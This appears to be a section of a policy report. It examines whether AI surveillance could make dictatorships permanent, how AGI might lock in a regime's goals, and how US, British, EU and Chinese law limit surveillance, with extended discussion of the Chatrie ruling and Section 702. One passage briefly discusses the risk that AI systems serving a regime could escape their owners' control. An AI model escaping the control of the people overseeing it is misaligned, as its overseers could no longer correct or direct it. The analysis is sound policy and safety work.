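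The data also end too early to cover language models. Frantz and colleagues' data on dictatorships and Xu's data on prisoners end in 2017, and the data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020. The 2026 conference paper is more recent but concerns cameras and face recognition. Cameras usually find protesters once they are in the street, whereas software that reads messages might find them while they are still deciding whether to go. If cameras are effective because they identify people, as the Chinese studies suggest, language models could have a larger effect than face recognition. They could also produce more false alarms than the police can handle, or cause organisers to return to meeting in person. No study has yet measured which of these happens.

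## Whether an AI-surveilled dictatorship could become permanent

No totalitarian regime has lasted a century. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Communists ruled Russia for 74. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for 78 years. Stable totalitarianism would require a regime to last for many centuries. The argument over whether that is possible depends on how earlier regimes ended and what future technology might change, because data on protests and police budgets cannot settle it.

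### The premises

According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, stable totalitarianism would require a totalitarian regime to arise, dominate the world or a large part of it, and entrench itself indefinitely. To entrench itself, the regime would have to survive foreign enemies, resistance at home, and changes of leader, each of which has ended past regimes.

| Premise | What surveillance adds | What else the regime needs |
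|---|---|---|
| A totalitarian regime arises | Some help against rivals and critics | Allies, force or an election victory |
| It dominates a great power or the world | Little | Control of a powerful government, or a large lead in weapons or AI |
| It removes outside rivals | Warning of secret weapons programmes | Military superiority |
| It removes internal resistance | A great deal | Police, soldiers or machines that obey |
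| It solves the problem of succession | Some help in screening successors | Leaders who do not die, or AI that keeps their goals |

The first premise is easy to accept. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classes about half the world's countries as autocracies. Most are not totalitarian, but some could become so. Surveillance strongly supports only the fourth premise. If AI surveillance works extremely well, that is a reason to expect dictatorships with less open opposition, but not enough reason to expect permanent ones.

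### Why earlier regimes ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan thinks most of the evidence suggests that totalitarian regimes were short-lived by accident rather than by nature. Only defeat in war removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good, so Caplan rejects the idea that these systems fell because they did not work.

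New leaders made the Soviet and Chinese regimes less brutal. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, released most of the slave labourers and killed far fewer people than Stalin had. Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. By 1985 the Soviet leadership was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years and chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. His moderate reforms escalated, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Caplan believes the party could have prevented this by considering only hardliners for the job.

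He also argues that new leaders often loosened control because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime can cut itself off, as Albania did and North Korea still does, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas, and eventually its neighbours may be strong enough to remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would avoid this dilemma, since there would be no free countries to envy or fall behind. A world divided among a few totalitarian states would also avoid it, to a lesser degree.

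Caplan expects better surveillance technology to make dissidents easier to find, but thinks it is "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer", because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was already enough to keep the Soviet Union in fear. In his view, the real threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. He worries more about brain scans that could expose such sceptics, genetic screening for obedience, and medicine that would let a dictator live indefinitely.

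This probably underrates what AI could do inside a ruling party. Gorbachev recalled that on the night before he became leader, he walked in the garden with his wife, out of reach of hidden microphones, and told her "we can't go on living like this". If a phone in his pocket had recorded the remark and software had understood it, his career might have ended. But Gorbachev did not intend to dissolve the Soviet Union, so there was no plan to do it for any device to detect. Surveillance can screen candidates for their current views, but a leader may govern for another thirty years and change his mind.

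Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years, and then last for at least another thousand, at 5 per cent. In a post for Econlib (2008) he called such an outcome "probably more likely than most people think". He also gave the chance under particular conditions:

- 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall
- 25 per cent if it falls to one
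- 3 per cent if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to decide how to use it
- 10 per cent if the same screening comes under extensive government regulation

He admits that these are guesses. They imply that he gave a single world state at most a 20 per cent chance, since a quarter of any higher figure would exceed his total of 5 per cent. They also show that he worried much more about political unification than about any device.

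Caplan therefore warns that if people become convinced that climate change or some new weapon will destroy humanity, they may accept a world government with sweeping powers, which a totalitarian movement could later capture. Bostrom's case for protective surveillance is open to this objection. Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed, but he thinks people have usually exaggerated such dangers. If his figures measure the effect of unification, creating a world state adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of totalitarianism. To be worthwhile, it would have to reduce the risk of something equally bad by at least as much. A treaty that limited one kind of laboratory would not have to meet this very demanding standard.

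### Holding a regime's goals fixed

A dictator cannot be sure that his successor will want what he wanted. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) explains how AI might remove this problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people can. The philosopher William MacAskill retells the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using the example of a dominant world power that wants to enforce a constitution for ever:

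1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so. The AGI might run the country, or every military and police machine might obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI.
3. It stores copies in several places, so that nobody can destroy them all at once.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

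The last step, reloading the original AGI, is the most important. American judges have to work out what the framers of their constitution meant, and they disagree. MacAskill compares reloading the AGI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them. The AGI's files need not decay, because software can compare copies and correct errors.

All this assumes that the government can give an AI system a goal and be confident that the system will keep it. Methods for doing so are still imperfect, and a mistake at the start would be preserved too. But if they worked, the government could replace officials with AI systems whose loyalty did not weaken, whereas surveillance can reveal that an official's loyalty has weakened but cannot prevent it from weakening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the same distinction, listing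 surveillance and lie detection separately from permanent AI values.

A regime that got this far might hardly need surveillance, because it would have no reason to spy on subjects whose preferences made them certain never to rebel. MacAskill expects that most of the beings in such a world would be AI systems whose preferences somebody had chosen, and that rulers could perhaps choose the preferences of human children too.

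Surveillance could still matter earlier, by keeping the regime in power until the technology arrives. MacAskill calls this kind of process "lock-in escape velocity". A government secures itself for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those 20 to secure 40 more. Seven such periods, each twice as long as the last, would add up to 1,270 years.

Whether an AI-surveilled dictatorship could become permanent depends on how quickly its risk of falling shrinks. If the risk stays at 10 per cent in every period, the regime has a 48 per cent chance of surviving seven periods, and it will fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, to 5 per cent and then 2.5, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. So a ruler does not need a perfect system at the start, but the regime must become markedly safer with each period. Past dictators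 often managed this for a while, until they grew old.

### The 80,000 Hours estimate

80,000 Hours estimates the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses. It gives a 25 per cent chance that future technology, particularly AI, will make permanent entrenchment technically possible, a 25 per cent chance that, if so, some leader or group will try to use it this way, and a 5 per cent chance that, if somebody tries, they will gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

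A quarter of a quarter is 6.25 per cent, and a twentieth of that is 0.3125 per cent, or 1 in 320. 80,000 Hours rounds this to 0.3 per cent, about 1 in 330. Changing the guesses has the following effects:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% (1 in 320) |
| Technology makes it possible: 75% instead of 25% | 0.9% (1 in 107) |
| Somebody tries: 75% instead of 25% | 0.9% (1 in 107) |
| Both of the above | 2.8% (1 in 36) |
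| The attempt succeeds: 25% instead of 5% | 1.6% (1 in 64) |
| The attempt succeeds: 1% instead of 5% | 0.06% (1 in 1,600) |

The second guess looks low. Rulers have tried to hold on to power throughout history, and MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that some would use such technology. The first guess may also be low. He cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus of a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045, although AGI might exist without making anyone's rule permanent. The third guess matters most because it could in principle rise twentyfold, and each of the others only fourfold.

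Surveillance mainly affects this third guess, and only part of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the 5 per cent is the product of a 20 per cent chance of overcoming outside rivals, a 50 per cent chance of then suppressing resistance at home, and a 50 per cent chance of solving succession. Perfect surveillance, under which resistance always failed, would double the total risk to about 0.6 per cent. If resistance at home is instead the main obstacle, with a 10 per cent chance of suppressing it and a 70 per cent chance of overcoming each of the other two obstacles, perfect surveillance would raise the total risk tenfold, to about 3 per cent.

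The first division seems more accurate, because foreign armies and ageing leaders have ended more totalitarian regimes than uprisings have. With either division, adding the whole increase to 80,000 Hours' published figure of 5 per cent would be wrong, because the organisation already had improved surveillance in mind when it chose that figure.

The 80,000 Hours estimate is closer to Caplan's than it looks, since a risk of 0.3 per cent in each of ten centuries comes to about 3 per cent in a thousand years. The agreement is weak evidence, however, because the two estimates are for differently defined outcomes and 80,000 Hours had read Caplan.

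Multiplying guesses also multiplies their errors. If all three guesses are too high or all are too low by a factor of three, the true figure is 1 in 8,600 or 1 in 12. A single chain can also leave out other routes. 80,000 Hours describes several, including conquest, the capture of an international institution and the collapse of a democracy, but does not estimate them separately. It says it is very unsure of the numbers, and when introducing the profile on the EA Forum, it adds that little has been written on the subject and that its views could easily change. The calculation helps show which assumption matters, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one of several per cent.

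### What could still bring such a regime down

Other countries are the most obvious obstacle, because they would have strong reasons to stop anyone from dominating the world and some of them have nuclear weapons. 80,000 Hours says its figure is low partly because it expects people to resist, so the low figure is no reason to relax. An aspiring world ruler would probably need a very large lead in AI, and Hadshar points out that runaway progress might not last, which would let competitors catch up. Caplan also doubted that the first country to make a breakthrough could keep it to itself for long enough.

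A regime might survive without conquering anyone, though. MacAskill suggests that if future weapons make defence much easier than attack, several powers could each keep what they hold indefinitely. Any free powers among them would still be an awkward example for the regime, as Caplan describes.

Economic stagnation is a weaker obstacle to permanent dictatorship than it used to be. Stalinist systems grew poor partly because frightened people do not share bad news or new ideas, but AI systems that do research might supply new ideas without needing any freedom. Chinese face-recognition firms have already become more productive by working for the police. A world government could also survive stagnation, since it would have no rivals to overtake it.

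Controlling the AI could be harder. Generals, engineers and the dictator's children would all have reason to fight over a system that commands the army. Anyone who can change its instructions can take over the state, but if nobody can change them, a disastrous mistake can't be corrected. Hadshar also describes how a foreign power with a strong advantage in hacking might disable many military AI systems at once, or turn them against their owner.

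*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. Secret police cannot frighten a program into confessing or obeying as they can a person, and automation may also leave the regime with many unemployed and angry citizens. A serious gap in this argument is that a government can delete or retrain a disobedient program. The paper is right that such regimes could not use fear, their usual tool, on the machines they came to depend on. But if the machines did escape control, people might still not be free after the dictatorship ended.

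The economist Robin Hanson doubts that goals can stay fixed for so long. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he observes that cities, firms and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change. Software can be copied for ever, but it also "rots". Reloading an original copy would partly solve this, because programs rot mostly when people patch them to suit a changing world. But the original would have to rule on matters its makers never imagined, and it might fail to recognise a threat or apply an old rule in a way that wrecked the economy. Hanson's objection therefore seems stronger against a regime lasting a million years than against one lasting three hundred.

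Technology can also help people resist. People in the Soviet bloc used photocopiers and fax machines to spread forbidden news, and encryption protects dissidents now. Language models could help a small group write, translate and plan, but only if its members can run them on machines the government does not watch. Overall, AI probably favours whoever controls the data centres and the phone network, which in most dictatorships is the state.

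### A century in one large country

A regime could do terrible harm without dominating the world. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which "one country is lost" because the government of a single large country uses surveillance, AI and other tools to entrench its rule. The government could buy, copy or steal these tools instead of inventing them. 80,000 Hours suggests that control of one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

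Surveillance could make such a regime much more likely to last a century. In data from Frantz and colleagues, the average dictatorship had a 3.7 per cent chance of collapsing in a given year. At that constant rate, its chance of lasting 100 years is about 2 per cent. If surveillance halved the yearly risk, which nobody has shown, the chance would rise to 15 per cent.

Even with the yearly risk halved, a regime's chance of surviving a thousand years is about one in 130 million. To have an even chance, it would need to cut its yearly risk to about 0.07 per cent, roughly a fiftieth of the average. The most secure regimes have better odds than the average one, but a permanent regime would still need to almost eliminate risks that surveillance does little to reduce, such as war and the choice of a new leader.

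A dictatorship needs only three or four successful handovers of power to last a century. The Kims have managed two without advanced AI, and their rule will reach a hundred years in 2048 if it survives. North Korea is small and very poor, partly because it has isolated itself, but a richer regime might not have to isolate itself. Caplan notes that ordinary authoritarian governments have lasted well, and that those that provide reasonable prosperity can let people see the outside world without demoralising them much. AI surveillance might let a government combine that prosperity with much tighter control.

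If such a regime made the lives of 300 million people 10 per cent worse for 100 years, as much good life would be lost as in about 75 million early deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. For a regime like Stalin's, 10 per cent may be far too low. If the rest of the world stayed free and the country eventually recovered, this would be a catastrophe but not an existential one.

An AI-surveilled dictatorship in one country could become an existential catastrophe if that country later dominated the others or, as MacAskill suggests, if it permanently kept a stable share of world power.

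## Laws that limit surveillance

A law can restrict which records an agency collects, how long it keeps them, how it analyses them or what officials do with the results, but most surveillance laws restrict collection. This mattered less when agencies had too few people to analyse what they collected. Few laws restrict how an agency may use language models on records it already holds lawfully.

### The Fourth Amendment and company records

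The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures". Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge may issue one only if there is probable cause (a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence) and the warrant describes what the police may search. Since a wiretapping case in 1967, the Supreme Court has held that intruding on something people reasonably expect to keep private counts as a search, even if the police don't enter a building.

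In the 1970s the Court made a large exception for records held by companies. It ruled in 1976 that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. In 1979 it ruled the same way about the numbers people dial. Lawyers call this rule the third-party doctrine. Banks and phone companies knew fairly little about their customers then. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) point out in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* that today the doctrine would leave even emails unprotected if courts applied it literally.

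In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police conduct a search, which generally requires a warrant, when they obtain seven days or more of records showing which phone masts a person's phone connected to. Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack shops had obtained such records for Timothy Carpenter's phone without a warrant. The Court reasoned that a phone follows its owner into homes and doctors' offices, that the records let police look into anybody's past, and that people can hardly avoid creating them. It did not decide whether police need a warrant for less than seven days of records.

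### *Chatrie v. United States*

Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) answered that question. In May 2019 a man with a gun had stolen $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and camera footage suggested that he was talking on a phone as he approached, but nobody knew who he was. Police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to find phones near the crime instead of information about a named suspect. It worked in three steps:

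1. Google supplied anonymous location data for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery.
2. The officers chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including outside the circle.
3. The officers chose three, and Google gave their names. One was Okello Chatrie.

The data came from Location History, a Google service that more than 500 million people had switched on. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

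On 29 June 2026 the Court held that the police had carried out a search. Six justices agreed on that result, but only five, including Justice Elena Kagan, supported the opinion she wrote, so accounts of the size of the majority differ. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to matter. Kagan replied that two hours of data can show who visited a psychiatrist or attended a political rally, and that Fourth Amendment protection has never depended on how much the police find. In her view, the danger is that the government can choose any two hours from a record of everything, which gives it "a virtual panopticon".

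The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location. Kagan noted that Google repeatedly urged people to turn the service on and warned Android users that their phones might not "work correctly" without it. She also wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do", reasoning that could protect much more than location data.

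Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote for a different reason. He would abandon both the expectation-of-privacy test and the third-party doctrine, and treat Location History as Chatrie's property even though Google stored it, since Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. This approach might protect a great deal of data that people store with companies. It might do less to protect people from data brokers, because people usually cannot edit the files brokers keep on them and may not know those files exist.

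The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to a federal appeals court, which must consider whether each of the three steps had probable cause and was specific enough. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have ruled the last two steps unlawful, because the officers decided whom to look at more closely without going back to a judge. The officers had at first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

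The ruling probably won't help Chatrie himself. Courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant later turns out to be defective. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that this exception will apply.

That was one of Justice Samuel Alito's main objections. He wrote that the Court had issued advice instead of deciding a case. He added that the procedure was obsolete, because Google moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and can no longer answer such warrants. On the law itself, he thought Chatrie had shared the data voluntarily and that a short search centred on a credit union was very different from tracking somebody for a week. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the first part of this dissent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed with Alito that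 it did not cover data about public movements that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed.

Alito is right that this exact search will not happen again at Google, but many other apps still collect people's locations, including Starbucks, according to NC Criminal Law. He also asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches. That is harder to answer, and the majority did not say.

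Laperruque and Ringrose add number-plate readers, drones and face recognition at protests to the list of open questions. Kagan wrote that an older case, in which police followed a car with a radio beeper, was different partly because the car was on public roads. By the same reasoning, police might not need a warrant to use a network of street cameras. Laperruque and Ringrose think this would be illogical, since the police could then record everyone who entered and left a church but would need a warrant to track people inside it.

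*Chatrie* limits collection. Police who obtain records with a valid warrant still face no general rule about what a model may infer from them.

### Buying what police would need a warrant to seize

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches and seizures, and buying data does not closely resemble either, because the broker agrees to sell and other customers could buy the same file. Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, found that some government bodies think the amendment applies to purchases, but that most have concluded they can lawfully avoid its limits by buying data. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 stops phone and internet providers from simply handing customers' records to the government, but it generally does not cover brokers who get their data from apps. According to Laperruque and Ringrose, ICE also argues that location data raises no Fourth Amendment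 problem if it is tied to an advertising number instead of a phone number. This argument is weak because the data shows where the phone is kept overnight, which can reveal who owns it.

In *Surveillance for Sale*, Resch recounts Laperruque's comparison between an agency buying phone data from a broker and paying a landlord $100 for a spare key instead of getting a warrant. The comparison is a little unfair to the agencies, because a landlord has no right to sell entry to a tenant's home, while a broker may have a contract that lets it sell the data. The dispute is therefore about whether the phone's owner meaningfully agreed to the sale. The law firm ZwillGen thinks this question will keep coming up, because *Chatrie* did not settle when people have truly shared their data with a company.

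*Chatrie* still makes the agencies' position harder to defend. If tapping "allow" does not count as sharing your movements with Google, it is hard to see why it counts as sharing them with a broker you have never heard of. But the agencies can argue from a passage where Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" the information, since buying it involves no demand. Elsewhere she wrote that the government conducts a search when it "accesses" the records, which would include buying them. The Court never discussed purchases, so lower courts will have to choose between these readings.

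Three months after Kash Patel testified to the Senate about the FBI's purchases, *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the FBI and DHS were still buying commercial location data.

The same story reports that the ATF, the agency that enforces federal gun laws, gave up Webloc, the advertising-data platform that Hungarian intelligence services also use. The ATF had used it for more than 300 searches without a warrant. In an arson case, a prosecutor and a judge both raised concerns, and the ATF had to get a court order for phone-mast records instead. After two members of Congress took up the matter, the ATF cancelled the contract, saying that the tool did not meet its needs. Pressure from Congress can therefore stop a purchase without a change in the law, but only if someone finds out about the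 purchase.

Congress has considered a general rule on government data purchases for years. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. A later bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee, S. 3893, would also restrict purchases, according to *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026). In November 2026, campaigners were still asking Congress to act. Laperruque and Ringrose expect the courts to take even longer, since agencies keep their purchases secret and the warrant in *Chatrie* was seven years old when the Supreme Court ruled on it.

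### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows agencies to target only foreigners who they reasonably believe are outside the United States. A special court approves the programme's rules once a year, but it does not approve individual targets. In 2025 there were an estimated 349,823 targets, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target emails someone in the United States, the agency gets both sides of the conversation.

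The FBI can then search the collected messages for the cousin's name without a warrant. Congress has been arguing about these searches, and in 2024 it wrote the bureau's internal approval procedures into law. By the FBI's own count, searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025. The intelligence agencies' annual report describes this rise as slight.

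These counts may become less informative as agencies use more AI. The law defined a query as using search terms to retrieve communications. If an analyst asks a model to summarise everything that foreign targets have been told about protests in Chicago, the answer may describe dozens of Americans whose names the analyst never typed. It is unclear whether the request would count as a query about any of them.

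At least one judge has treated analyzing data as an intrusion separate from collecting it. In a ruling that became public in January 2025, a federal trial judge in New York held that the FBI should have had a warrant to search Section 702 data for messages of Agron Hasbajrami, a terrorism defendant, even though the government had collected the messages lawfully. The judge still allowed the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith. The ruling does not bind other courts, but a limit on AI analysis would need similar reasoning.

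Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress extended it first to 30 April and then to 12 June, after the Senate blocked a three-year renewal that the House had passed. Another attempt failed in the House on 11 June, when 19 Republicans joined 199 Democrats in voting against it, according to the campaign group Free Press in *House Blocks Extension of Section 702 Spying Powers* (2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the law lost much of its Democratic support because President Trump had just chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily.

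The law's built-in repeal took effect the next day. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes that the repeal also covered neighbouring sections. These included the requirement for a court order to target Americans abroad, so the lapse also removed a protection.

The collection did not stop, because the special court had approved a new one-year certification in March and the law lets agencies continue until it expires on 17 March 2027. Senator Chuck Grassley had warned that companies might go to court and that some collection could stop, News From The States reported. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants a warrant rule, answered that the law was clear and that companies that refused to comply would risk heavy fines.

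In November the heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Baratta (2026) argues in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the new majority would probably have reformed the programme. More than 25 civil-society groups objected to the plan and asked for a warrant rule, and Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. The most recent account, from 4 December, gives no sign that the negotiators had decided. A warrant rule would protect only Americans, so the agencies could still search freely for foreigners abroad.

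### The Privacy Act, states and cities

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main federal law about records the government already holds. It forbids agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents use their First Amendment rights, such as speech and protest. It comes closer than any other federal statute to banning lists of protesters. But the ban does not apply if another statute authorises the record or if the record is relevant to an authorised law-enforcement activity, and an agency can describe a great deal of work as law enforcement.

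Most of the Act's other duties apply only to files that officials look up by a person's name or number, so they may not cover a model that searches by description, such as for people who have complained about a certain factory. Agencies can also share records for any "routine use" they have announced in advance. Some duties to inform the public seem easy to ignore, since DHS never published the required privacy assessment for ELITE, the Palantir app that its deportation officers use.

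States and cities have passed some of the strictest rules, which together cover most of the steps in surveillance. In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict purchases, requiring its agencies to get a warrant or similar order before buying sensitive data. New Hampshire limits retention by requiring police to delete a number-plate scan within three minutes unless it matches a wanted car, while Virginia allows 21 days. San Francisco limits analysis through a 2019 ban on the use of face recognition by city departments, including the police.

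These laws show that legislators can write precise limits, but none of them controls the FBI or ICE. Local police can also get around them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked neighbouring forces to run face searches on their behalf.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act is unusual because it regulates the analysis of surveillance data. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using cameras in public places for live face recognition, which compares every passer-by with a watchlist. There are exceptions for finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, for preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and for locating suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency,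 police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

Police who search recorded footage fall under weaker rules. The Act classes the systems used for these searches as high-risk, so police can use them if they meet certain duties. In many cases they will need official approval for a search. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2027. The Act also bans sorting people by their faces or other biometric data to infer their politics or religion, but it has no similar ban on inferring someone's politics from their shopping.

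The Act's biggest gap is national security, which it excludes entirely. If a police force and an intelligence service use the same software on the same crowd, the Act covers only the police.

Intelligence services have to respect the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, partly because it needs to find unknown threats. But the Court required safeguards at every stage, including independent approval at the outset, supervision while the operation runs, and independent review afterwards. Britain's old system violated the Convention because a minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants, because applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and because terms linked to a particular person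 needed no prior internal approval. One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, thought the judgment too permissive and warned that the Court had opened the gates to an electronic Big Brother in Europe.

The judgment covers every step from interception to the use of the results, so it is broader than anything the US Supreme Court has said. But it assumes that software filters the messages, that people then read a few of them, and that the intrusion is greater when people do the reading. A language model can interpret every message before an analyst sees one. Courts could treat this as filtering, which needs fewer safeguards, or as reading. Treating it as reading seems better, because a short summary of someone's messages can reveal as much as the messages do.

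Britain had replaced the old system by the time of the judgment. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister and a judicial commissioner (a current or former senior judge) must both approve a bulk warrant. To read the intercepted messages of someone known to be in the British Islands (the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man), analysts need a further warrant for that person. American campaigners want a similar requirement for Section 702.

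The British Act also covers data that agencies buy. An agency needs a warrant to keep or examine a "bulk personal dataset", meaning records mostly about people of no interest to it, even if it bought the data openly. The warrant must state the purposes for which analysts may examine the data. This limits analysis, although the purposes can be broad. A 2024 amendment relaxed the rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy.

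### China

Chinese law is fairly strict with companies. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires them to have consent or another legal basis for handling personal data. Rules in force since June 2025 also forbid them to make a face scan the only way to prove one's identity if another way exists.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also applies to state bodies, but it lets them process whatever data they need for their legal duties, without telling people if doing so would interfere with those duties. Cameras in public places must be necessary for public security, which is the purpose the police want them for. Regulations that took effect in April 2025 require operators of such cameras to keep footage for at least 30 days, whereas American and European retention laws usually set a maximum. Under the National Intelligence Law of 2017, organisations and citizens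 must also support the state's intelligence work. These rules may well protect people from private businesses that scan faces, such as estate agents, but they do little to protect anyone from the police, especially as the Communist Party controls the courts.

### The governments' case

The US government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). The office of the Senate Republican Leader (2026) lists official examples, such as information on fentanyl shipments. It also quotes officials who say searches for Americans helped diplomats before they negotiated for the release of hostages held abroad. Supporters add that the programme has more oversight than any similar one in the world.

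The 60 per cent figure is a good reason to keep collecting intelligence on foreigners, but a poor argument against a warrant rule, which would affect only searches for Americans, of which there were about 20 a day in 2025. The hostage example is more relevant, because the FBI may want to search for an American victim, and no judge could find probable cause against someone who has done nothing wrong. A law could deal with this by making exceptions for emergencies and for people who consent. Those exceptions would not cover the hardest case, in which an agent has a vague suspicion about an American and needs the search to find out whether it is justified. A warrant rule would sometimes stop that search, and people might occasionally die as a result.

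*Chatrie* is an example of ordinary policing. An armed robbery investigation had stalled until police got three names from geofence data. Alito wrote that the resulting evidence may have included a matching gun, nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the bank teller, and a confession. But the police had first asked a magistrate for a warrant, so the case is better evidence that these searches are useful than that warrant requirements prevent them.

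The agencies can fairly ask why the police should not buy data that any advertiser can buy. The usual answer is that the police, unlike advertisers, can arrest people. Justice Alito also thinks legislatures should take the lead in setting rules for new technology, but his argument is less persuasive because Congress has not passed a rule on data purchases.

### A list of likely organisers

Suppose a federal agency buys a year of location and purchase records for a city of a million people from a broker, then uses a model to list the 500 residents most likely to organise protests. The model picks people who arrived early at past marches, visited one another beforehand and bought megaphones or large amounts of poster board. The laws of the United States, Britain and the European Union would treat each step roughly as follows.

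| Step | US federal agency | British intelligence agency | Police in an EU country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the records | Probably no warrant, though *Chatrie* makes this less certain | No warrant | Needs a basis in national law |
| Keeping them | Privacy Act, with its law-enforcement exception | Warrant from a minister and a judicial commissioner | No longer than necessary |
| Running the model | No general rule | Must fit the purposes in the warrant | Strict necessity for data that reveals political opinions |
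| Acting on the list | Probable cause for an arrest, often much less for other measures | Depends on the measure | Limits on fully automated decisions |

In the United States, the agency's use of location data is the most open to legal challenge, because a court might extend *Chatrie* to data the government buys. Its use of shopping records is safer, because Alito wrote that an Amazon purchase history falls squarely within the third-party doctrine, and the majority did not contradict him. If the agency lost the location data, it could try again with the shopping records and any other data for sale.

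A government agency might not need to buy data, because the government already holds tax, border and benefits records. ICE has used addresses from Medicaid and reviewed tens of millions of voter records. A ban on purchases would not stop an agency from running a model over files like these, so it would need to be paired with a rule about analysis. Congress could, for example, forbid agencies from using software to infer people's political activity unless they already had grounds to suspect a particular person of a crime. For now, the clearest prohibition on such analysis may be in the AI company's terms of use, which is partly why Anthropic's attempt to keep such terms in its military contracts ended up in court.

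The law offers more protection when the agency acts. Organising a protest is not a crime, so being on the list is not probable cause for an arrest. The First Amendment also forbids officials to punish people for protesting. But an official can delay someone's visa, order a tax audit or send two officers to talk to them, and the person affected would have to prove the official's motive.

People on the list would also struggle to challenge it before anything happened to them. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), opponents of the Vietnam War sued the US Army for keeping files on civilian protesters. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they could not sue merely because the files made them afraid to speak. In 2013 it dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not prove that anyone had intercepted their messages. A criminal defendant may learn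 about the surveillance at trial, but an organiser whose visa renewal never arrives may not know that the list exists.

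## Limits set by officials, overseers and AI companies

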